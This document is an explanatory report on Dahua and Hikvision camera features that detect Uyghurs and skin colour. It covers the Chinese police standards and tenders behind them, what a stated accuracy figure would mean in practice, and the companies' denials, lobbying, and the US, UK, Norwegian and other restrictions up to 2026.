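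Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports that in March 2019, Dahua staff recorded in an internal test report that a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" had passed. A classifier cannot tell from a face where someone lives, so this warning must have combined the ethnicity result with other information, probably a database of local residents. The article also dates two documents to December 2019 and March 2020, after Dahua was added to the Entity List, that describe Uyghur warnings in Heart of City, Dahua's software for city management and policing. A guide to another police tool lists "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" as a category to track, but does not explain how police would decide who belonged in it.

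The test report is the best evidence that Dahua built a working function, because it records a result and not just a category. But it doesn't show that any police force received a warning. Biometric Update wrote that the systems "sent" warnings to Chinese police, while the Los Angeles Times said it was unclear whether anyone had used the features outside testing. Dahua did not answer questions from the newspaper or IPVM.

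In a general response to reports of this kind, Dahua wrote in a blog post that "our engineers did conduct related research in the past" on features such as skin colour and ethnicity. It said it had never provided the technology to any customer "for the purpose of racial or ethnic identification". Its later denials were broader. Dahua's *Questions on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), updated that December, says the company has never developed a product designed to identify or target a specific ethnic group. Past research could be consistent with that statement, but a tested warning for "non-local Uyghurs" in police software is much harder to reconcile.

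IPVM quoted another version, in which Dahua said it had never developed such solutions "for commercial use". IPVM took this to mean that Dahua had developed them for the government. The phrase does not support that conclusion, since selling software to the police is also commercial and Dahua may only have been distinguishing products from research. IPVM made this argument in an open letter urging Dahua's employees to resign, so it was advocacy as much as reporting.

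Dahua responded differently in October 2022, after IPVM found specifications for four Dahua cameras that listed race, skin colour and the facial attributes of people from Xinjiang and Tibet. Dahua accepted that the text was genuine, thanked IPVM for pointing out the "error" and said it was "deeply troubled and concerned", according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*. It said the documentation was wrong and did not say that the cameras had the function.

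Dahua openly defends skin colour detection. In July 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua was selling cameras with the feature in Germany, France and the Netherlands. A Dahua guide listed the possible results as "yellow", "black" and "white", and VOA's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* (2023) confirmed this on Dahua's Chinese website. Dahua called identifying general categories of skin colour "a basic feature of a smart security solution". Dahua's earlier development kit had the same three categories. In 2021 Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company, told the Los Angeles Times he had found a "race" filter in Dahua's desktop software while searching footage for the police.

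Dahua's defence depends on the difference between singling out one group and classifying everyone. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, a page of questions and answers, Dahua promises never to develop products that identify "a single ethnic, racial or national group". An alert for Uyghurs alone would break that promise, but software that sorts everyone by skin colour could comply with it and still let a user search for every Black person on a recording.

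IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* reports that a programming guide for a Dahua residential security platform specifies a Uyghur man whose religion is Islam. These details probably belong to a sample resident's record rather than the output of ethnicity detection, because a camera cannot read someone's religion from their face. The guide suggests that Dahua designed the platform to hold residents' ethnicity and religion, which a housing manager or the police could use without any classifier.

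### Police standards and tenders

Chinese police asked for these functions in writing. In 2017 IPVM found a draft face-recognition standard from the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police authority, that called for "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published the draft. Other standards are in force, and they list ethnicity as a data field without naming Uyghurs. Healy identifies Hikvision as a co-author of three:

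| Standard | Scope | Relevant fields |
|---|---|---|
| GA/T 1400.3-2017 | Police video and image systems nationwide | Skin colour and ethnicity, as attributes police can search |
| DB41/T 1514-2017 | Security systems in residential districts, Henan province | Skin colour and ethnicity |
| DB4403/T 43-2020 | Camera networks in industrial parks, Shenzhen | Skin colour and ethnicity, as part of face data |

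Dahua and another manufacturer, Uniview, also co-wrote the national standard, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. Dahua said that it "was not involved in creating the database section" that mentions ethnic groups. Hikvision did not address its authorship when asked. Asher-Schapiro reported in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that the company said it was committed to human rights and did not oversee how customers operated its products.

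The standards officially make the ethnicity fields optional, but a company that supplies copies of the standards told IPVM that buyers should treat "recommended" as "mandatory". In November 2020, for example, a tender for a small housing project in Beijing required cameras that met one of these standards.

Healy argues that co-authorship shows Hikvision helped make the policy of detecting Uyghurs. The standards alone don't establish that. Police can fill in an ethnicity field from an identity card, so the field does not prove that software classifies faces. The skin colour field is stronger evidence, because identity cards do not record skin colour and a person or software has to judge it from the image. Hikvision may have worked on other parts of the documents, as Dahua says it did, but its engineers almost certainly knew what police wanted to record.

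Tenders are more explicit. IPVM found 12 projects outside Xinjiang, dated January 2018 to October 2019, that required Uyghur detection. They ranged from Gansu in the northwest to Fujian on the southeast coast. Most of the buyers were police, but one was a court in Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi, which wanted face analysis that could distinguish "Uyghur, Han". Another project, in the eastern city of Suqian, was a renovation of old housing estates. IPVM believed there were more, because Chinese agencies often leave such documents online only briefly.

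The 12 tenders were for projects in 11 provinces and regions. None of them shows who supplied the software, and IPVM could not identify the suppliers. The China Project wrote that IPVM had found Hikvision technology tracking Uyghurs in 12 provinces. If that refers to these tenders, it is wrong about both the supplier and the number of provinces.

Tenders and standards also do not show how widely police use the function. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Chinese authorities were already using face recognition to look for Uyghurs, and its headline referred to 500,000 face scans in one month. This is evidence that the technology was in use, but not that it was used across the country or that Hikvision or Dahua were involved. Greg Walton, who studies Chinese police databases at the Canadian think tank SecDev, told Asher-Schapiro that many databases already had fields for race and skin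 colour but that police did not always fill them in.

### What 90 percent accuracy would mean

On its camera page, Hikvision promised at least 90 percent accuracy but did not define accuracy. It could mean, for example, that the camera misses 10 percent of Uyghurs and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. If 10,000 people walked past such a camera in a city outside Xinjiang, and 100 of them were Uyghur, it would flag 90 Uyghurs and 990 other people.

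| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not Uyghur | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The camera classifies 90 percent of the people correctly, but only 90 of its 1,080 alerts, or about one in 12, are correct. False alerts outnumber correct ones because the crowd has far more non-Uyghurs than Uyghurs. The 2017 draft police standard required only 70 percent accuracy. If the camera missed 30 percent of the Uyghurs and wrongly flagged 30 percent of everyone else, the same crowd would produce 70 correct alerts and 2,970 false ones.

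The result changes with the population. In the Aksu area of Xinjiang, where about 80 percent of residents are Uyghur, a camera with 10 percent error rates would produce 7,200 correct alerts and 200 false ones per 10,000 people. Almost all the alerts would be correct, but they would be nearly useless for picking anyone out because most passers-by would trigger one. This may be why Dahua tested a warning for "non-local Uyghurs", and why many of the known tenders come from places where few Uyghurs live.

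The real error rates are unknown, because neither company has published tests of these functions on street footage. IPVM expected serious problems, based on its experience with other products rather than tests of these ones. Even software that identifies gender makes many mistakes, and the facial differences between ethnic groups are subtler. Charles Rollet, who wrote many of IPVM's reports, told VOA that darkness and shadows can also cause a camera to misidentify skin colour.

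More accurate software would lead police to wrongly stop fewer people, but it would also make Uyghurs easier to track. Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, told IPVM that the technology amounts to "specific targeting of one group of people" for persecution. That objection would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

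## Company defences, lobbying and later restrictions, 2018 to 2026

Hikvision and Dahua both rejected the October 2019 Entity List decision. Dahua protested that it lacked "any factual basis", according to IPVM's *Dahua Co-Founder Says Human Rights Sanctions Shows Strong Dahua Technology*. Hikvision said it took human rights concerns seriously and had already hired a lawyer to review its work in Xinjiang.

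Dahua's statement is hard to accept as worded, because the company had reported the Yarkant contract to the Shenzhen stock exchange. It could have made the narrower claim that supplying the police did not make it a party to abuses. Less than a week after the listing, Dahua's co-founder Zhu Jiangming told a Chinese newspaper that US controls showed "we indeed have a strong technological capability".

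Hikvision also argued that the sanctions were political. The complaint has some merit, since the US and China were in a trade war in 2019 and the published rule gave no evidence about either company. But even if the US government had a political motive, the requirements in the Xinjiang tenders would be the same. On a call with investors in May 2019, Hikvision also said that countries interpret human rights differently and that the company had to follow Chinese law and respect China's views.

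Hikvision's most common defence is that a manufacturer doesn't control what customers do with its cameras. According to Healy, it told Reuters in 2019 that it did not know where or how people used its products. Hikvision (2021) repeated the point in a letter to Britain's surveillance camera commissioner: "Operational matters are not within our remit." This is plausible for most of its business, since a shopkeeper who buys a camera from a distributor doesn't tell Hikvision how it is used. It is much less plausible for the five Xinjiang projects, which Hikvision had contracted to run.

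### The British commissioner's questions

Fraser Sampson, a lawyer and former police officer, was the surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales from 2021 until October 2023. The office promotes a code of practice for public cameras but cannot inspect or punish anyone. In July 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended banning Hikvision from the UK, saying it supplied the main camera technology in the internment camps. Hikvision told its British partners that this was "unsubstantiated" and politically motivated, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Refuses UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner Inquiries On Human Rights Abuses* (2021).

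Sampson asked Hikvision whether its cameras had been in the camps, whether it claimed not to have known, and whether it accepted that crimes were being committed against Uyghurs. Hikvision directly answered only the last question, saying it was "not a competent arbiter" and mentioning "clashing geopolitical views".

In *Letter from Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to Ambassador Pierre-Richard Prosper*, Sampson (2021) then checked the claim about Hikvision's remit against the Pishan contract. Sampson noted that the contract was for 21 years, with one year for construction and the rest for operation. Hikvision took on the commercial risks, including those of operation and maintenance, and the government took on the "legal and policy risks". Sampson concluded that operations were "expressly within the company's contractual remit".

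The contract contradicts what Hikvision wrote, but it does not show whether the company's staff did more than maintain the system. The division of risks mainly determines who loses money if something goes wrong, not who monitors the screens.

Sampson also held Hikvision to the United Nations principles on business and human rights, which the company said it had fully implemented. Under these principles, companies should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it, so it is not enough for a supplier to say that someone else operates the cameras. Companies should also release enough information for outsiders to judge their response.

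In *Letter from Justin Hollis Marketing Director Hikvision UK & Ireland*, Hollis (2022) then asked for a private meeting to keep commercially sensitive information out of the media and off "anti-Hikvision and anti-China platforms". Two days later, in *Letter from BSCC to Justin Hollis Marketing Director Hikvision UK Ireland*, Sampson (2022) replied that he could not see how his questions involved commercial confidentiality. He offered to meet once Hikvision had answered them. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *UK increases scrutiny on government use of Hikvision cameras*, Hikvision complained that Sampson relied on misinformation and that he would meet only if he could publish what was said.

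Sampson (2023) asked Hikvision about the camps again in October 2023, a week before he left office, in *Letter from Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to Hikvision*. Hikvision replied on 6 November. According to Moore (2023), in *Hikvision publishes response to Surveillance Camera Commissioner Office*, the company denied a claim that it had demanded a non-disclosure agreement and quoted the conclusion of its own lawyer's review. Moore's summary includes no answer on whether Hikvision cameras had been in the camps.

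### The Norwegian finding

Norway's Council on Ethics advises the country's sovereign wealth fund on which companies not to invest in. At the end of 2018, the fund held Hikvision shares worth about 954 million kroner. The council's *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020) found an "unacceptable risk" that the company was contributing to serious human rights abuses.

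The council relied partly on news reports and IPVM's research, but also obtained procurement documents that were no longer public. It reasoned that surveillance of mosques and streets exposed people to arbitrary detention, that Hikvision had agreed to build and run such surveillance, and that the company knew what the systems were for. Because the contracts ran for 11 to 21 years, the council expected the risk to continue.

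Hikvision did not answer the council's specific questions. After seeing a draft, it objected to the use of "outside news and media" and said it was a misunderstanding to think the company knew what was going on in the camps. Hikvision may not have known how detainees were treated, but it is much harder to believe that it did not know it was equipping camps, because the Pishan and Moyu tenders included camp surveillance.

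The recommendation never took effect. In September 2020 Norway's central bank, which manages the fund, said the fund no longer held the shares, so the Council on Ethics withdrew the recommendation but did not retract its findings.

### The Prosper review

Hikvision's main evidence in its defence is a review by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who worked at the law and lobbying firm Arent Fox. Hikvision says the review began in January 2019. IPVM says the company hired Prosper that May, but Hikvision had already disclosed the review in an April report. The review covered the five Xinjiang projects and Hikvision's compliance policies, internal controls and corporate structure.

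Hikvision published one conclusion from the report in April 2021. Prosper's team did not find that the company had entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", had knowingly or intentionally committed abuses itself, or had acted "in wilful disregard". Neither Hikvision nor Arent Fox has released the full report, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the team examined or whom it interviewed.

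Hikvision had given the Norwegian council a fuller account more than a year earlier. It said the investigators had also found several weaknesses in its compliance system and corporate structure, and that managers had begun to carry out the investigators' recommendations. Hikvision later told Sampson that it had set up a technical ethics committee, appointed compliance staff across the company and added a compliance review before app launches. It did not say that it had changed anything in the five projects.

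IPVM argues that the published conclusion "effectively admits" that abuses took place, because it denies only that Hikvision committed them knowingly. That goes too far, since a lawyer can rule out intent without deciding whether abuses happened. Hikvision's bigger problem is that its critics did not judge it by intent. The Norwegian council told it that intent did not determine whether a company had contributed to abuses, so the council's finding could stand even if Prosper was right about what Hikvision meant to do.

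### Hikvision's complaints about IPVM

Hikvision has also attacked IPVM, the source of much of the evidence. In 2017 the head of its North American business compared IPVM's reporting to a supermarket tabloid's "lies and misrepresentations". In July 2021 Hikvision left the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, saying it no longer wanted to share membership with IPVM. It also filed a complaint with Congress accusing IPVM of lobbying officials without registering.

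IPVM received the complaint in August 2021 without knowing who had sent it. IPVM reviewed its contacts with officials and decided it did not have to register.

Hikvision is right that IPVM is not a detached observer. Healy published his 2022 white paper while the US Treasury was considering much harsher sanctions on Hikvision, and argued that the sanctions would fit existing US policy. But Hikvision's own financial reports confirm the five projects, and the company has made its other work in Xinjiang harder to check. According to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*, Hikvision removed every job listing for its Urumqi office and a map showing a research centre in Xinjiang after IPVM asked about the centre.

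### Lobbying in Washington

The law firm Sidley Austin began representing Hikvision in June 2018, two months before Section 889 became law. By May 2019, Burson-Marsteller and Mercury Public Affairs were also lobbying for the company's US subsidiary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Tech Company In U.S. Crosshairs Spends Big on K Street* (2019). Hikvision recruited former politicians from both parties.

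| Lobbyist | Former position | Known work for Hikvision |
|---|---|---|
| David Vitter | Republican senator, Louisiana | Arranged meetings with US officials in 2018 |
| Rick Boucher | Democratic congressman, Virginia | On Sidley Austin's contract in 2019 |
| Barbara Boxer | Democratic senator, California | Registered as a foreign agent by January 2021, then quit |
| Toby Moffett | Democratic congressman, Connecticut | Joined Mercury's lobbying in 2021 |
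| Drew Willison | Chief of staff to Senator Harry Reid | Hired in May 2022 |

In a call that IPVM obtained, Vitter was said to have arranged for Hikvision's chief executive, Hu Yangzhong, to meet senior State and Commerce officials in October 2018. Despite these meetings, a committee that includes both departments put Hikvision on the Entity List a year later. Harwell (2021) reported in *Chinese surveillance firm builds influence in Washington* that Moffett's assignment included the defence authorization act and contacts with the State, Treasury and Commerce departments.

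Lobbyists for foreign companies can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires less detail about contacts and payments than the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Vitter registered as a foreign agent, but Sidley Austin registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act for four years. It switched in October 2022 "solely in response to a request" from the Justice Department, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). Willison also registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, and did not tell Axios whether he would switch.

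Sidley Austin reported receiving about $7.4 million from Hikvision between 2018 and 2022, an average of about $850,000 every six months. The total included $500,000 that it had disclosed for the first quarter of 2022, according to National Review. By 2025 the work had shrunk. Sidley Austin's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) lists receipts of $152,022 for the six months to September, and the only political contact it lists is an email asking an FBI liaison officer for contact information.

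Not all of this money paid for lobbying. Sidley Austin describes its work as advice on complying with US laws, with outreach to Congress and the administration as one part. IPVM's *It's time to shut down the foreign dictator lobbying racket* lists a headline that puts the lobbying spending of Hikvision's US subsidiary at $17 million, twice Huawei's. The $17 million presumably includes payments to the other firms.

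These filings and reports include no figure for Dahua, so they don't show whether it lobbied on a similar scale. Dahua joined Hikvision in fighting US communications regulators in court.

### Restrictions after 2019

Governments kept adding restrictions, mostly because they feared spying or hacking. The main ones were:

| Date | Authority | Measure | Company affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | US president | Ban on American investment | Hikvision |
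| March 2021 | US communications regulator | Covered List | Both |
| November 2022 | US communications regulator | Halt to approvals of new models | Both |
| November 2022 | UK government | Ban on new cameras at sensitive government sites | Both |
| February 2023 | Australian defence department | Removal of cameras from its buildings | Both |
| March 2023 | US Commerce Department | Entity List, Xinjiang subsidiaries | Hikvision |
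| December 2023 | Quebec government | Ban on government use | Both |
| June 2025 | Canadian government | Order to close Canadian operations | Hikvision |
| April 2026 | Indian government | Ban on Chinese cameras in government buildings and critical infrastructure | Hikvision and other Chinese makers |
| June 2026 | US communications regulator | Import ban on older models | Hikvision, probably Dahua |

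Some of the bans are narrower than they sound. According to Moore, the British government told Hikvision in August 2023 that its policy did not extend to private businesses or other public authorities. Hikvision then announced that it was recommitting to the British market. Canada went further and, on national security grounds, ordered the company to close its business there. In September 2025 a federal court rejected Hikvision's request to overturn the order.

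The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has restricted ordinary commercial sales, which Section 889 does not. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them. In 2021 the FCC put Hikvision and Dahua on its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable national security risk, and Congress told it to stop authorizing such equipment. In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new products from both companies until they could show how they would keep their products out of the uses listed in Section 889. Models it had already approved stayed on sale.

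Both companies sued, arguing that their cameras did not belong on the FCC's Covered List because the cameras were not essential to communications networks. In April 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the listing, ruling that Congress had endorsed it. But the court found the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad and told the agency to write a new one, which could narrow the restrictions.

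The FCC gave itself the power to restrict previously approved equipment in October 2025, and on 26 June 2026 it said it would extend its import ban from new models to older ones, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Mullick names Hikvision among the companies affected. Dahua is probably affected too, because the 2022 order covered it.

Hikvision has argued in the same appeals court that the FCC has no authority to revoke existing authorizations on national security grounds. The judges did not seem persuaded at the hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

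Rules that took effect on 13 October 2026 also bar new devices that contain smart components from companies on the Covered List. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the FCC first used the rules nine days later, against a video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rules could also stop another brand from selling a new camera built around Hikvision or Dahua components.

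In 2023 the Commerce Department added five Hikvision subsidiaries to the Entity List, one for each of the 2017 Xinjiang projects. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* names them as Luopu Haishi Dingxin, Moyu Haishi, Pishan Haishi Yongan, Urumqi Haishi Xinan and Yutian Haishi Meitian, each followed by "Electronic Technology". Luopu is the Chinese name for Lop County. The listing closed a gap, because Entity List restrictions on a parent company did not automatically apply to a separately incorporated subsidiary.

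In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed party. In November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The five project companies remained restricted because they were listed by name, but the suspension lifted the restrictions on other Hikvision and Dahua subsidiaries.

### The withdrawal from Xinjiang

In December 2024, first Hikvision and then Dahua disclosed that it had ended five projects with local governments in Xinjiang. Biometric Update, citing the Financial Times, reported that Hikvision's contracts had reached a long-term "maintenance phase". Hikvision's Pishan contract had been due to run until 2040. Biometric Update also reported that some of Dahua's projects had already ended when it made the disclosure, while others were still operating.

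Dahua gave no reason. Observers presumed that Hikvision wanted to avoid new sanctions under Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. His choice for secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had accused Hikvision of complicity in China's camps. Financial pressure may also have played a part. Many Chinese local governments were short of money, Dahua's largest project had stalled in 2018, and Hikvision's profit for the first nine months of 2024 was down 8.4 percent.

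The authorities probably kept the surveillance systems after the contracts ended early, since they would have had little reason to dismantle them. The original terms already required Hikvision to hand over the equipment without payment when each contract expired. Neither Biometric Update article says who took over the systems' operation or whether the companies still supply parts and software updates. The announcements covered only those ten projects, not the Hikvision platform that officials in the Aksu area said most of the region's command centres used, or cameras that police bought from distributors.

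### The companies in late 2026

The exits have not ended the US restrictions. Section 889 still applies to both companies, both remain on the Entity List, and the FCC tightened its rules twice in 2026.

Dahua has sold most of its American business. It sold the camera brand Lorex to a Taiwanese company for $72 million in a deal completed in 2023, and its US subsidiary to another Taiwanese buyer in 2024. The Texas attorney general sued Lorex in February 2026, alleging that it still had ties to Dahua. Hikvision still had a US subsidiary in late 2025, when Sidley Austin filed its statement.

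Both companies have grown despite losing American government customers and easy access to American parts, though they might have grown faster without the restrictions. Hikvision's revenue in 2025 was 86 percent higher than in 2018, the year before the Entity List decision. Dahua's revenue in 2024 was about 32 billion yuan, some 70 percent higher than in 2017.
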